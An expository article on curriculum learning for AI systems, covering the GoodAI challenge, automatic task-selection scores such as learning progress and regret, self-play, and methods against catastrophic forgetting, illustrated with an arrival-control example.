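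An agent in the competition exchanged single characters with its environment and received a reward of −1, 0 or 1. Nothing marked the end of one task and the start of another. In the harder "mini-tasks", the agent worked with simple grammars, for example by deciding whether a string of characters fit a pattern. GoodAI broke these down into "micro-tasks", each teaching one skill the mini-tasks required. In the simplest, the agent had to discover which character earned a reward and keep sending it.

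In the published code of the General AI Challenge, an agent passes a version of a task by answering 10 questions in a row correctly. Once it has seen enough to work out the answers, it has 50 questions in which to do this, and a wrong answer resets the streak to zero. An agent that fails to do this in time can no longer pass that version, but it gets some extra time to explore before the environment starts a new one, perhaps with a different character to find. After a set number of passes in a row, the agent moves on to the next task. Agents had 24 hours to finish the whole curriculum.

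Ten correct answers in a row are unlikely to come from lucky guessing, since an agent choosing at random among four characters would manage it about once in a million attempts. But they are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that is wrong 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of getting any particular ten questions right. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in a hundred cases, an examiner would need about 300 correct answers in a row, even if the cases were independent and typical of the real job. A threshold that is sensible for moving an agent to the next lesson may therefore be far too low for deploying it.

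*Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reported more than 500 registrations from 56 countries. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning* page, these led to 13 submissions, eight of which included a working agent. GoodAI tested the agents on a secret curriculum that modified and extended the public one. It also used a "scrambler", which was supposed to favour general solutions and made the test considerably harder. No agent finished, and the best completed almost 25% of the tasks. Some spent all 24 hours on the first task. The jury named no winner but split $7,000 among four entrants for their ideas.

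GoodAI announced that it would repeat the round in 2018, but its *Round results* page lists only this round and one on how to avoid a race to build AI.

The failure is weak evidence about whether curricula work. Every agent faced the same sequence, so weaknesses in the agents can't be separated from weaknesses in the lessons, and the agents date from before large language models. The lessons were certainly hard to write. In the comments below the launch announcement, Rosa (2017), *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, a programmer admitted that he had failed the simplest task himself. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that some of the people who tested the curriculum had not got through the initial tasks either, though somebody had solved every task. He wrote that people found the advanced tasks easier because of their biases. The designers' order from easy to hard therefore didn't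 match the order of difficulty for people, and may not have matched it for the agents. Poliak agreed that developing the right curriculum was "half of the problem".

### Prerequisites taken from solved problems

The solution to a problem contains information about what a learner needs to know first. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, use this information to build a curriculum without an expert. Their learner is a planning program that stores "methods", which break a large task into smaller ones. When it has no method for a task, it prompts a language model for one, checks the suggestion and saves it if it works.

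One of their examples is a package that has to travel from an address in one city to an address in another. The curriculum builder works in four steps:

1. It generates a small random problem of this kind and asks a language model for a full solution. The model returns the individual actions, the subtasks they accomplish and which actions belong to which subtask.
2. A program simulates the actions one by one, checks that each is possible and that the package arrives, and discards solutions that fail.
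3. For each subtask, the program notes the situation just before its first action. In the example, a truck takes the package to the airport in the first three actions and a plane flies it to the other city in the next three. The situation after action 3 therefore becomes the starting point of an exercise in air transport, and the one after action 6 the start of another exercise in truck transport.
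4. The program sorts the exercises from the lowest-level subtasks to the highest and puts the original problem last.

By the time the learner attempts the whole delivery, it should already have methods for the truck and the plane.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested this in four artificial domains: a factory, search and rescue, package transport, and a version of package transport with random words in place of the familiar names. The training problems were tiny. In the transport domain they averaged 54 facts, compared with 406, 806 and 1,606 for the small, medium and large test problems. Xu and Muñoz-Avila compared the automatic curriculum with one that a human expert had written and with no advance training. They limited the language model to 30 queries.

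Without advance training, the planner failed on the medium and large problems in the factory and disguised domains. The language model sometimes suggested a step that looked reasonable but led to a dead end much later. The planner then had to backtrack one step at a time, making new queries at each step, until it ran out of queries. With the automatic curriculum, it learned most of the methods it needed beforehand and could learn the rest during the test. It learned all of them beforehand with the expert's curriculum and needed no queries during the test in any domain.

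The savings varied more between domains. In the two easier domains, the language model generated more text in total with the automatic curriculum than without a curriculum, because it also had to solve the training problems. In the two harder domains, it generated about as much or less, even on the small test problems. Like most training, the curriculum saves effort overall when the later work is difficult or there is a lot of it.

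The experiment doesn't show that the order of the exercises mattered, because no planner received the same exercises in a random order. It compared planners that had practised with a curriculum to one that had not practised. People also did more of the preparation than "automatic" suggests. They had already named the subtasks and described the conditions and effects of every task and action in a form that a program can check. The method finds which of these subtasks a problem needs and arranges them. To use it for arrival control, an analyst would still have to decide that "detect a conflict" is a subtask, and would need a reliable simulation of wind and pilots to check the solutions.

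### Where handmade curricula fall short

Building a curriculum by hand takes a lot of expert time. The analysis of arrival control required people who understood both the job and machine learning, and most of the entries for the workload task are still marked "TBD". Rosa and Feyereisl listed the demand for manpower among the main risks of their approach. When procedures change, somebody also has to revise the lessons as well as retrain the machine.

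A harder problem is that a learner may not divide the job into the same parts as the experts. Q and R fly at the same speed, so a system could detect their conflict from the distance between them, 2 nautical miles, without predicting a landing time. A neural network trained mostly on aircraft with equal speeds might learn to do this. It would pass the conflict lesson but fail when a fast jet follows a slow propeller aircraft from farther away. Or a system that learns the whole job by trial and error might slow Q and let R overtake, a solution the experts' scheme doesn't include. Rosa and Feyereisl asked more generally what to do if agents with different designs discover skills in a different order, and left the question open.

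Decomposing a task can make a system easier to check, even if it doesn't speed up learning. If the system predicts a landing time as a step towards its decision, an examiner can check that prediction separately, which is useful in a job where people need grounds for trust. This works only if the later steps actually use the prediction.

The full 2018 method also has no known trial. Bieger and Thórisson planned to measure learning speed, data efficiency and transfer between tasks, and had some of the tests ready for the simplified job, but their report contains no training results. They considered NARS and AERA the most suitable systems, but estimated that preparing NARS would take a graduate student about a year, even with expert help, and that AERA would take two person-years or more because its original developers had left the university.

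The simplified job is small enough that a controlled comparison would take fairly few resources. It would need at least three copies of the same learner with equal amounts of practice: one that follows the planned order, one that gets the same lessons shuffled, and one that works on the whole job from the start. If the shuffled lessons worked as well as the ordered ones, the benefit would come from practising the parts, and the experts would not need to put them in order.

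## Curricula chosen by a program, and when the order of training matters

Researchers have often compared ordered and shuffled lessons for neural networks, and the shuffled lessons have often worked just as well. Order matters mainly when something is scarce, such as training time, clean data or, in reinforcement learning, reward. Programs that choose a curriculum therefore tend to keep looking for tasks the learner is ready to learn from, rather than follow a fixed sequence.

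### Ordered and shuffled examples

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, defined a curriculum as a training mixture that changes over time:

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z)

Here P(z) is how often example z occurs in the real task, and W_λ(z) is a weight between 0 and 1. As λ goes from 0 to 1 during training, no weight may fall, the mixture must become more varied, and every weight must end at 1. So the teacher starts with easy examples and adds harder ones until the learner is practising the real task.

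In one of their experiments, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart in small grey images. It trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before switching to the full range of shapes. The network could make up to 256 passes through the data, and it did best on new images when it spent the first 128 on the easy shapes. A network that trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the benefit didn't come only from seeing more examples. In another experiment, a language model first trained only on Wikipedia passages made up entirely of the 5,000 most common words, and each later pass added 5,000 more words. It ranked the correct next word at about 16th out of 20,000, compared with 17th for a model that had all 20,000 words from the start. The difference was statistically significant but small.

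Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020, *When Do Curricula Work?*) ran a much larger comparison, training over 25,000 image classifiers, and found less benefit from ordering the examples. They tried 180 schedules for enlarging the training set, each with easy examples first, hard examples first, and a random order. The random order tested whether enlarging the training set helped by itself. The best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck, so they compared it with the best of 180 averages from ordinary shuffled training. With the full training time of 35,200 steps, no order did significantly better than ordinary training. Putting easy examples first did help when they cut training to 1,760 or 352 steps, or when some of the labels were wrong.

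Wu and colleagues also found that networks of similar design learn images in much the same order even when the data are shuffled. A network trained on all the images at once still gets the easy ones right first. This may be why imposing an order often helps so little.

### Speed, final score and the learning rate

Whether a curriculum helps also depends on how you measure the benefit. The head start is how well the learner does on the target task before practising it. The time to threshold is how much training it needs to reach a chosen score, and the final score is its score when training ends. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) illustrates the last two. The experimenters cut the first level of the game into six segments, rearranged them, and trained a simple reinforcement learner for 10,000 episodes on each arrangement.

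| Order of segments | Episodes to 50% wins | Episodes to 80% wins | Final win rate | Runs ending below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,771 | 3,472 | 94.7% | 0 of 10 |
| Random (average of ten orders) | 3,333 | 4,065 | 89.0% | 1 of 50 |
| Reversed | 6,586 | 7,142 | 48.5% | 4 of 10 |

With the original order, the agent needed about a sixth fewer episodes to reach 50% than with a random order, and its final win rate was about six points higher. The reversed order was far worse. But rearranging the segments also creates a different level, and some of these levels may be harder to play.

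In language-model pretraining, a curriculum mostly makes learning faster. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, ordering the text by six measures of difficulty, such as sentence readability and variety of vocabulary. The better curricula reached the shuffled baseline's performance in 18 to 45% fewer steps. When the text was in strict order from easy to hard, most of this lead disappeared by the end of training. Using the curriculum only as a warm-up before shuffled text gave lasting improvements of up to 3.5%.

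Whether a curriculum works can depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Engineers normally reduce it towards the end of training to steady the result. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted 30 billion tokens of web text from lowest to highest quality. At a constant learning rate, the sorted text worked clearly better than shuffled text. With the usual reduction, most of the advantage disappeared, because the best text arrived when the updates were smallest. Luo and colleagues then reduced the rate less and averaged the weights of the last few saved copies, which raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffled text with the usual reduction.

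*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that changing the learning rate schedule can completely reverse the ranking of data orders. In over 250 runs, the experimenters gave partly trained models a fixed amount of specialised text, mostly mathematics, along with additional ordinary web text. Introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better if the learning rate fell throughout. With a constant rate, it was better to save all the mathematics for the end. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only in the last 10 to 40% of the remaining training. Zhang and colleagues used a constant learning rate, so their gains may be smaller under the schedules that most developers use.

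The effect of ordering probably also depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), three language-based orderings made training more stable than a random order in small models, but the difference narrowed as the models grew. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders text by its estimated influence on training and reports gains over random order of up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and 4.6 for another, but its experiments deliberately used little data. The evidence that sorting text by difficulty helps a large model with plenty of data is weak.

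### Why order should matter more when reward is rare

In supervised learning, even a very hard example provides a direction for adjusting the network's weights, but in reinforcement learning, a task that the agent never completes provides none, because every attempt scores the same.

Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row, and an agent starts out getting each step right half the time. It will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. If it first practises a version with only five of the steps, it will succeed about once in 32 attempts. Once it gets each of those five steps right 95% of the time, its chance on the full task is 0.95⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about one in 41. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) makes this argument formally for one class of reasoning problems, where the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the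 solution under direct training, but only polynomially with a curriculum.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a task it initially never solved, so it received no reward. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as did three methods designed for sparse rewards. The model learned the task when half its training problems were smaller stars, with five branches of five points, which it could sometimes solve. A copy trained only on the smaller stars solved about 65% of the large ones.

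Only some kinds of easy problem helped. Stars with two branches of five points didn't, because the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. Stars with five branches of two points didn't either, because the model could look up the answer without searching.

Prakash and Buvanesh mixed easy and hard problems throughout training, and the model learned the easy ones first because only those gave it any reward. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses this process mathematically. If each difficulty level is only moderately harder than the last, the model starts to succeed on the next level while the current one still gives it a useful signal. If the gap is too large, training stalls for a long time between levels.

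This helps explain why staged curricula have done poorly in controlled tests with language models. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 9 billion weights on arithmetic and logic puzzles, using five schedules with the same number of updates for each. No schedule was consistently better than random order. On one type of arithmetic problem, a 1-billion-weight model's accuracy at the hardest levels rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 27% with random order and 28% with easy problems first. The model solved 95% of the simplest problems before this training, so the random mixture gave it plenty of reward from the start. Mordig and colleagues compared only final performance, and they note that a curriculum may still affect how quickly models learn.

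In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that training in stages hurt performance. With a fixed budget of 220,000 logic tasks, a uniform mixture beat a three-stage curriculum, which beat a six-stage one. They suggest that each change of stage overwrites some earlier skill, and that the model then uses part of its budget to adapt. Their evidence comes from one training run per schedule on a very small model, with 107 million weights. But they also point out that several papers that reported benefits from curricula, including *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), did not hold the total budget fixed.

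A reasonable default, then, is to include tasks at every level of difficulty, with no large gaps, and to keep the earlier ones in the mixture. A program can also shift the proportions as the learner improves, so that less practice goes to tasks it has mastered or can't yet begin to learn.

### The automatic loop

An automatic curriculum repeats four steps:

1. Sample a batch of tasks from the current distribution, which gives each task a probability.
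2. Train the agent on them.
3. Measure how well it did on each task.
4. Give each task a score for how useful more practice on it is likely to be, and update the distribution to match.

The program usually reserves part of the practice for tasks chosen at random. Otherwise, a task with a score of zero would never come up again, and the program couldn't detect that the agent had become ready for it.

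The methods differ mainly in how they score a task. The three scores that follow use information from training, so no expert has to rank the tasks by difficulty.

#### Learning progress

Learning progress is the change in performance on a task over a period of training:

LP = P(later) − P(earlier)

If an agent's success rate at spacing aircraft in a crosswind goes from 30% to 50%, its learning progress is 0.20. To predict future progress, the program extrapolates from recent progress, usually by fitting a line through the latest measurements.

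Many versions of learning progress use the absolute value of the change in success rate, so a decline also counts. If success in calm air drops from 95% to 80% while the agent practises in wind, the calm-air task scores 0.15 and gets more practice. This lets the program respond to forgetting without anyone planning a revision lesson. Learning progress gives no guidance on tasks where the agent has never succeeded, because they all score zero, however close the agent is to succeeding.

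#### Success variance

When the outcome is either success or failure and the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). It is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 it is 0.09, and at p = 0 or p = 1 it is zero.

This score suits a common way of training language models, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all attempts get the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. For G independent attempts, the probability of this is

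pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight attempts and p = 0.9, all eight have the same result 43% of the time, so almost half the computing spent on such problems is wasted. At p = 0.5, this happens less than 1% of the time. *VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance within each group of attempts to choose problems, and reports better results than standard methods on five mathematics benchmarks with two models.

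Suppose a simulator has three weather settings, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time in calm air, 50% in wind and never in a gale. The settings' scores are 0.09, 0.25 and 0. A program that divides 80% of the practice in proportion to these scores, and the rest equally, gives 28% to calm air, 65% to wind and 7% to gales.

The program has to estimate p, which means predicting it for problems the model hasn't tried yet. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows how such a prediction can mislead. Suppose half of a set of problems have p = 0.99 and the other half have p = 0.01, and the predictor can't tell them apart. It will predict 0.5 for all of them, which looks ideal, but eight attempts at any one of them will all get the same result 92% of the time. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains its predictor on how much the rewards actually varied across the attempts at each problem.

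#### Regret

Regret is the gap between the best return anyone could achieve on a task and the agent's own return:

regret = V(best) − V(agent)

An impossible task has no regret, since even the best possible agent would fail it. This makes regret a useful reward for a program that designs tasks, because a program rewarded for the agent's failures could just produce impossible tasks.

In 2020 Michael Dennis and colleagues built this idea into PAIRED, which trains three networks together. One designs environments, such as mazes, and the other two try to solve them. The designer's reward is the second solver's score minus the first solver's, an estimate of the first solver's regret. The designer gets no reward for a maze that both solvers can solve or that neither solver can. It has to find mazes that are solvable but still too hard for the first solver, and these become more complex as that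 solver improves. In theory, if the three networks reach a point where none can gain by changing, the first solver minimises its worst-case regret.

Training three networks against one another is difficult, and later methods simplified the designer's job. Prioritized Level Replay generates levels at random and returns to those with high estimated regret. ACCEL (2022) also makes small changes to the levels it has kept, so complexity builds up gradually. In *CLUTR* (2022), the designer chooses grids from a compressed representation learned beforehand.

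Regret-based methods all have to estimate regret, because the best possible return is normally unknown. In 2024 Alexander Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual estimates were poor at identifying levels that the agent could solve sometimes but not always. In their tests, leading regret-based methods either did no better than training on random levels or needed a lot of tuning to beat it. Choosing levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, worked better.

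The table compares the three scores on invented tasks from arrival control, with success as the only reward.

| Task | Success before → now | Best possible | Learning progress | Success variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 0.95 → 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Crosswind | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Outcome decided by a coin toss | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
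| Sudden runway closure | 0 → 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Impossible schedule | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the program chooses tasks by success variance, the coin toss ranks as highly as the crosswind, although practice can't improve the agent's results on the coin toss. If it chooses by regret, the runway closure comes first. The agent needs to learn to handle the closure eventually, but it may get no reward there yet. If the program chooses by learning progress, it selects the crosswind and leaves out the closure entirely.

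### Curricula that generate new tasks

A program that only selects tasks from a fixed set will run out of useful ones once the agent has mastered them all, so some programs also create tasks.

*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes a way to generate environments and compares a generated sequence of six with random sequences of the same length. Agents trained on the generated sequence reached a 100% success rate at every training budget. Agents trained on random sequences reached 10% on the shortest budget and 63% on a longer one. Sorting the random environments by complexity raised the success rate on the shortest budget only to 13%. This suggests that the choice of environments mattered much more than sorting them from simple to complex.

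In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy of itself, so the difficulty rises as the agent improves. Two equal players each win about half their games, the rate at which success variance is highest. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, starting from random moves. SPIRAL, a 2025 project by Bo Liu and colleagues, applied self-play to language models. A model with 4 billion weights played Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, against continually updated copies of itself. It improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, although it had practised neither. Self-play is harder to apply to arrival control because pilots and controllers aren't opponents, but one network could create traffic problems for another to solve.

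Language models can also write their own problems. In Absolute Zero (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model writes short programs and then has to predict a program's output, work out its input, or reconstruct the program from examples. A computer checks the answers by running the programs. For writing a problem, the model gets a reward of 1 minus its average success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never succeeds. A problem solved one time in ten gives a reward of 0.9, so this reward favours harder problems than p(1 − p) does. A coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 with no human-written training problems.

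These methods all need a reliable way to score the agent's attempts, such as a simulator, the rules of a game or a computer that runs code. If the simulator that scores generated traffic problems gets the effect of wind wrong, more practice trains the agent to handle wind that behaves differently from real wind.

### Forecasting what a task will be worth later

The scores described so far rate a task by what the agent might learn on that task, whereas a teacher assigns multiplication tables to prepare students for algebra. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) tried to add this kind of foresight in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*.

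They first asked when it is best simply to train on the task with the most expected progress. This is certain to be best if all tasks are equally important, practice on one task has no immediate effect on the others, and practice doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. These conditions rule out most of the reasons for having a curriculum. In general, the value of practising a task also includes its effects on other tasks and on all later training, which are very hard to measure.

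Pappalardo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, predict these effects before training. Their agent played Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and combat in randomly generated worlds. Its 256 goals, each described in text, ranged from simple ones to ones with many intermediate steps. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

Gemini answered two kinds of question, five times each, with the goals in a different order every time. For every pair of goals, it judged whether learning one would help with the other. For every goal, it also named up to three others that the agent should master before direct practice was likely to work, or judged that the agent could start on the goal straight away. The curriculum program combined the answers about pairs with measured learning progress:

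score = √|LP| × (importance + downstream value)

A goal's downstream value is a weighted sum of the importance of the unsolved goals it should help with. Each link in the chain multiplies the contribution by 0.3 and by the share of the five answers that included the link. If all five answers linked getting a wooden pickaxe to placing a furnace, the furnace would add 0.3 times its importance to the pickaxe's downstream value. If only three did, it would add 0.18 times its importance. A goal two links away would add 0.09 times its importance if all five answers included both links.

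The answers about readiness controlled a separate 10% of the practice. These sessions went to goals the agent had rarely or never achieved, favouring those whose named prerequisites it could already achieve. In one run, once the agent learned to collect 32 pieces of wood, it got more practice at collecting 64, which it had never yet done.

In one set of experiments, only a single target goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps, these were the average success rates over five runs:

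| Target | With forecasts | Learning progress only | Practice on the target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Collect 64 wood | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Place a furnace | 79% | 0% | 0% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the forecasts sped up learning but had little effect on the final result. Practice on the target alone failed there too. Most of the benefit came from the downstream values, while the predictions of readiness sometimes helped and sometimes caused delays.

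The learning-progress program was at a disadvantage in this test. Only the target had any importance, so the program could not distinguish useful practice goals from useless ones and chose among them at random. The large gaps therefore show the value of knowing which tasks are relevant, and a human expert's list of prerequisites might have helped as much. As a check, the experimenters shuffled the goal labels in Gemini's predictions. Some of the benefit remained, but in the successful runs on the dungeon and furnace, the shuffled version happened to give a high value to a real prerequisite. Results also varied a lot from run to run.

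When all 256 goals counted equally, the effect of forecasts depended on the learner. An agent limited to the game's basic actions learned a little faster with forecasts but ended at about the same level as with learning progress alone. Another agent could also use behaviour it had learned for other goals as subroutines. With forecasts, its average success rate was 31.3%, compared with 25.5% without them, and it achieved 41.3% of the goals at least occasionally, compared with 31.6%. A curriculum that teaches building blocks helps a learner more if it can reuse them, as one would expect from the argument for cumulative learning.

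Selecting goals of intermediate difficulty did worse than selecting them by learning progress for both agents. The p(1 − p) score has succeeded elsewhere, so no score is best for every learner. The forecasts also had limits that matter for a real job. Gemini made them once, from a detailed description of the game, and they covered only helpful effects, so they did not show whether practising one skill might damage another.

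### How automatic curricula fail

A program that chooses tasks by absolute learning progress can count noise as learning. Suppose an agent's success rate on a task is stuck at 50%, and the program measures it with 20 attempts at a time. Two successive measurements will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, purely by chance, so the program will treat the task as worth practising. More attempts per measurement reduce the problem but use up training time. The problem is worse for a program that chooses tasks by success variance, because even a perfect measurement can't distinguish a half-learned skill from a task whose outcome is random.

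The curriculum can also drift towards tasks that don't matter. In a large enough set of tasks, an agent can always make progress on something, such as handling ever stranger traffic patterns that no airport would allow. A generator rewarded only for difficulty is rewarded for producing such tasks. People usually address this by weighting tasks by importance or reserving some practice for the real job. In the single-target Craftax tests, for example, at least 4 of every 64 practice goals were the target, whatever the scores were. If the tasks leave out variations that matter, the agent may also learn the wrong goal while scoring well.

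For an agent in a safety-critical job, the worst failure is to neglect training on rare but dangerous cases. Suppose the agent handles an engine failure on approach correctly 99% of the time. Success variance is then 0.0099, about 4% of its maximum, and eight attempts will all succeed 92% of the time. Learning progress will also be close to zero. The program will therefore move on to other tasks, though an aviation authority would not accept one failure in a hundred.

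Regret can do better here if the reward reflects the harm. With the earlier penalty of 1,000 points for a conflict, an agent that causes a conflict in one of every hundred attempts scores about 10 points less per attempt than a perfect agent, a loss equal to what a safe landing earns. But a program that tests each task 20 times will usually record no failures, and so estimate the regret as zero.

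A program that selects cases by score can choose only from those in the task set. If the simulator draws its traffic from ordinary days, engine failures may rarely come up. People who know the job therefore have to add such cases by hand, reserve a share of the practice for them, and test the agent on them separately.

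## Learning new tasks in the network's weights without losing old ones

An automatic curriculum can restore a skill that an agent has started to forget, but the forgetting comes from how training changes the network's weights. A training step that reduces the error on the current task can increase the error on an earlier one, and ordinary training doesn't check for this.

### How training on one task overwrites another

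Consider a network small enough to follow by hand. It predicts how many minutes late an aircraft will land:

delay = w₁ × rain + w₂ × wind

Rain and wind are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. The first task is storms, which bring both and delay aircraft by 4 minutes. Training starts with the rain weight w₁ and the wind weight w₂ at 0 and raises them equally, since they contribute equally to the prediction, until w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 2. The second task is rain without wind, which delays aircraft by 1 minute. The network predicts 2, so training lowers w₁ to 1 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect when there is no wind. The network now predicts the correct delay for rain without wind, but it predicts 3 minutes for a storm instead of 4.

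The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3 would solve both tasks, so the network had enough capacity for both. It forgot because both tasks use w₁, and only rain counted towards the error while it trained on rain.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, give the general rule for a small training step. If the old task's error is at a minimum, a step of size η along the new task's gradient g raises the old error by about

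(η² / 2) gᵀ H g

where the matrix H describes how steeply the old error rises in each direction. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the step as well as its size. In the example, lowering w₁ by 1 spoils the storm prediction, but lowering w₁ by 1 and raising w₂ by 1 leaves it at exactly 4.

Larger networks also forget earlier tasks. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 2 million weights to add numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, then add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, learning each new task wiped out the network's accuracy on the earlier ones.

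### Loss of plasticity

After long training on changing data, a network can also become worse at learning new tasks than a fresh network would be. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated this with pictures from ImageNet, and an extended version appeared in *Nature* in 2024. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then another two, and so on for 2,000 pairs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the last, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. The experimenters tested the network on each pair right after training it on that pair, so forgetting can't explain the decline.

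One cause of plasticity loss is units that output zero for every input, because they pass back no gradient and training can't reactivate them. The *Nature* team kept the network plastic by continually resetting a tiny share of its least useful units to new random values. Earlier that year, Clare Lyle and colleagues had found several independent causes and shown that fixing only one was often not enough. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reported that deep networks made only of linear layers don't lose plasticity, which suggests that non-linear units are part of the problem.

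Restoring a network's plasticity, or ability to learn, doesn't necessarily stop it from forgetting. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), game-playing agents lost much of their ability to learn as the games changed. A different type of unit helped them keep learning, but they still couldn't make good use of what they had learned before. Conversely, freezing every weight prevents all forgetting but also prevents all learning.

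### Measuring transfer between tasks

Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after training on task i, and let b(j) be an untrained network's score on task j. For T tasks, David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed these measures in 2017:

backward transfer = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

forward transfer = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], for j = 2 to T

Suppose a network learns three tasks, and an untrained network scores 0.10 on each.

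| After training on | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Task 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

By the end, the network's score has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60 on task 1 and from 0.88 to 0.80 on task 2, so backward transfer is (−0.30 − 0.08) / 2 = −0.19. The network scored 0.20 on task 2 and 0.30 on task 3 before practising each one, so forward transfer is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = +0.15.

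Backward transfer means little without the scores on the diagonal, because a network that never learns anything has nothing to forget and scores zero. Forward transfer as defined here measures only a network's head start on a task, so it would miss a network that starts task 3 at 0.10 but learns it in half the usual time.

Nobody has a full list of the tasks a large language model can do, so researchers usually report the model's gain on the new task and its average drop on a set of standard benchmarks.

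### Four remedies and what they cost

The table applies each remedy to the network that predicts delays, after it has learned storms and then rain.

| Remedy | Error on rain (minutes) | Error on storms (minutes) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | None |
| Replay | 0 | 0 | Storage and training time, both growing with the number of old tasks |
| Weight penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | Two more stored numbers per weight, and less freedom to learn later tasks |
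| Separate module | 0 | 0 | New weights for every task, and a way to choose between modules |
| Distillation on storm inputs | 0 | 0 | Storing and running a second copy of the network |

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. With storms back in the mixture, training reaches w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. Engineers have to choose how much old data to include, and the best proportion varies between subjects. *Finetune Once* (2025) points out that finding it takes a lot of computation. Trying one, two, three, four and five parts of old data to each part of new means processing, in total, 20 times as much data as the new data alone.

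Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to important weights:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ / 2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. In the example, the storm prediction depends equally on both weights, so they have the same F. With F and λ set to 1, training stops at w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 2, and both predictions are wrong by half a minute. The penalty considers each weight separately, so nothing raises w₂ to compensate for a lower w₁.

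The benefit in language models has been small. Yu and colleagues had two models train themselves on medical questions about anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. A penalty of this kind raised final accuracy on the three subjects by between 0.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

Separate modules add new weights and leave the old ones frozen. A common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a large frozen one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA module trains about 66,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. Giving each task its own module protects old tasks from damage but also keeps them from benefiting from later learning. If a series of tasks shares a single module, later tasks can overwrite what earlier ones learned. When Marek and colleagues trained a model on mathematics after general web text, LoRA learned less and forgot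 more than ordinary training.

Distillation trains the network to reproduce the outputs of a frozen earlier copy while it learns the new task. The choice of inputs matters because some of the old copy's outputs are wrong. Its output for storms, 4 minutes, is worth keeping, but its output for rain alone, 2 minutes, is the mistake the new training is meant to correct.

A language model can generate suitable inputs itself. Marek and colleagues gave a small Llama model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its original training data, such as a medical trial report and a piece about Cinderella. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on those passages, which almost eliminated forgetting. By contrast, ordinary training on passages from another model's training data caused more forgetting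 than using no replay.

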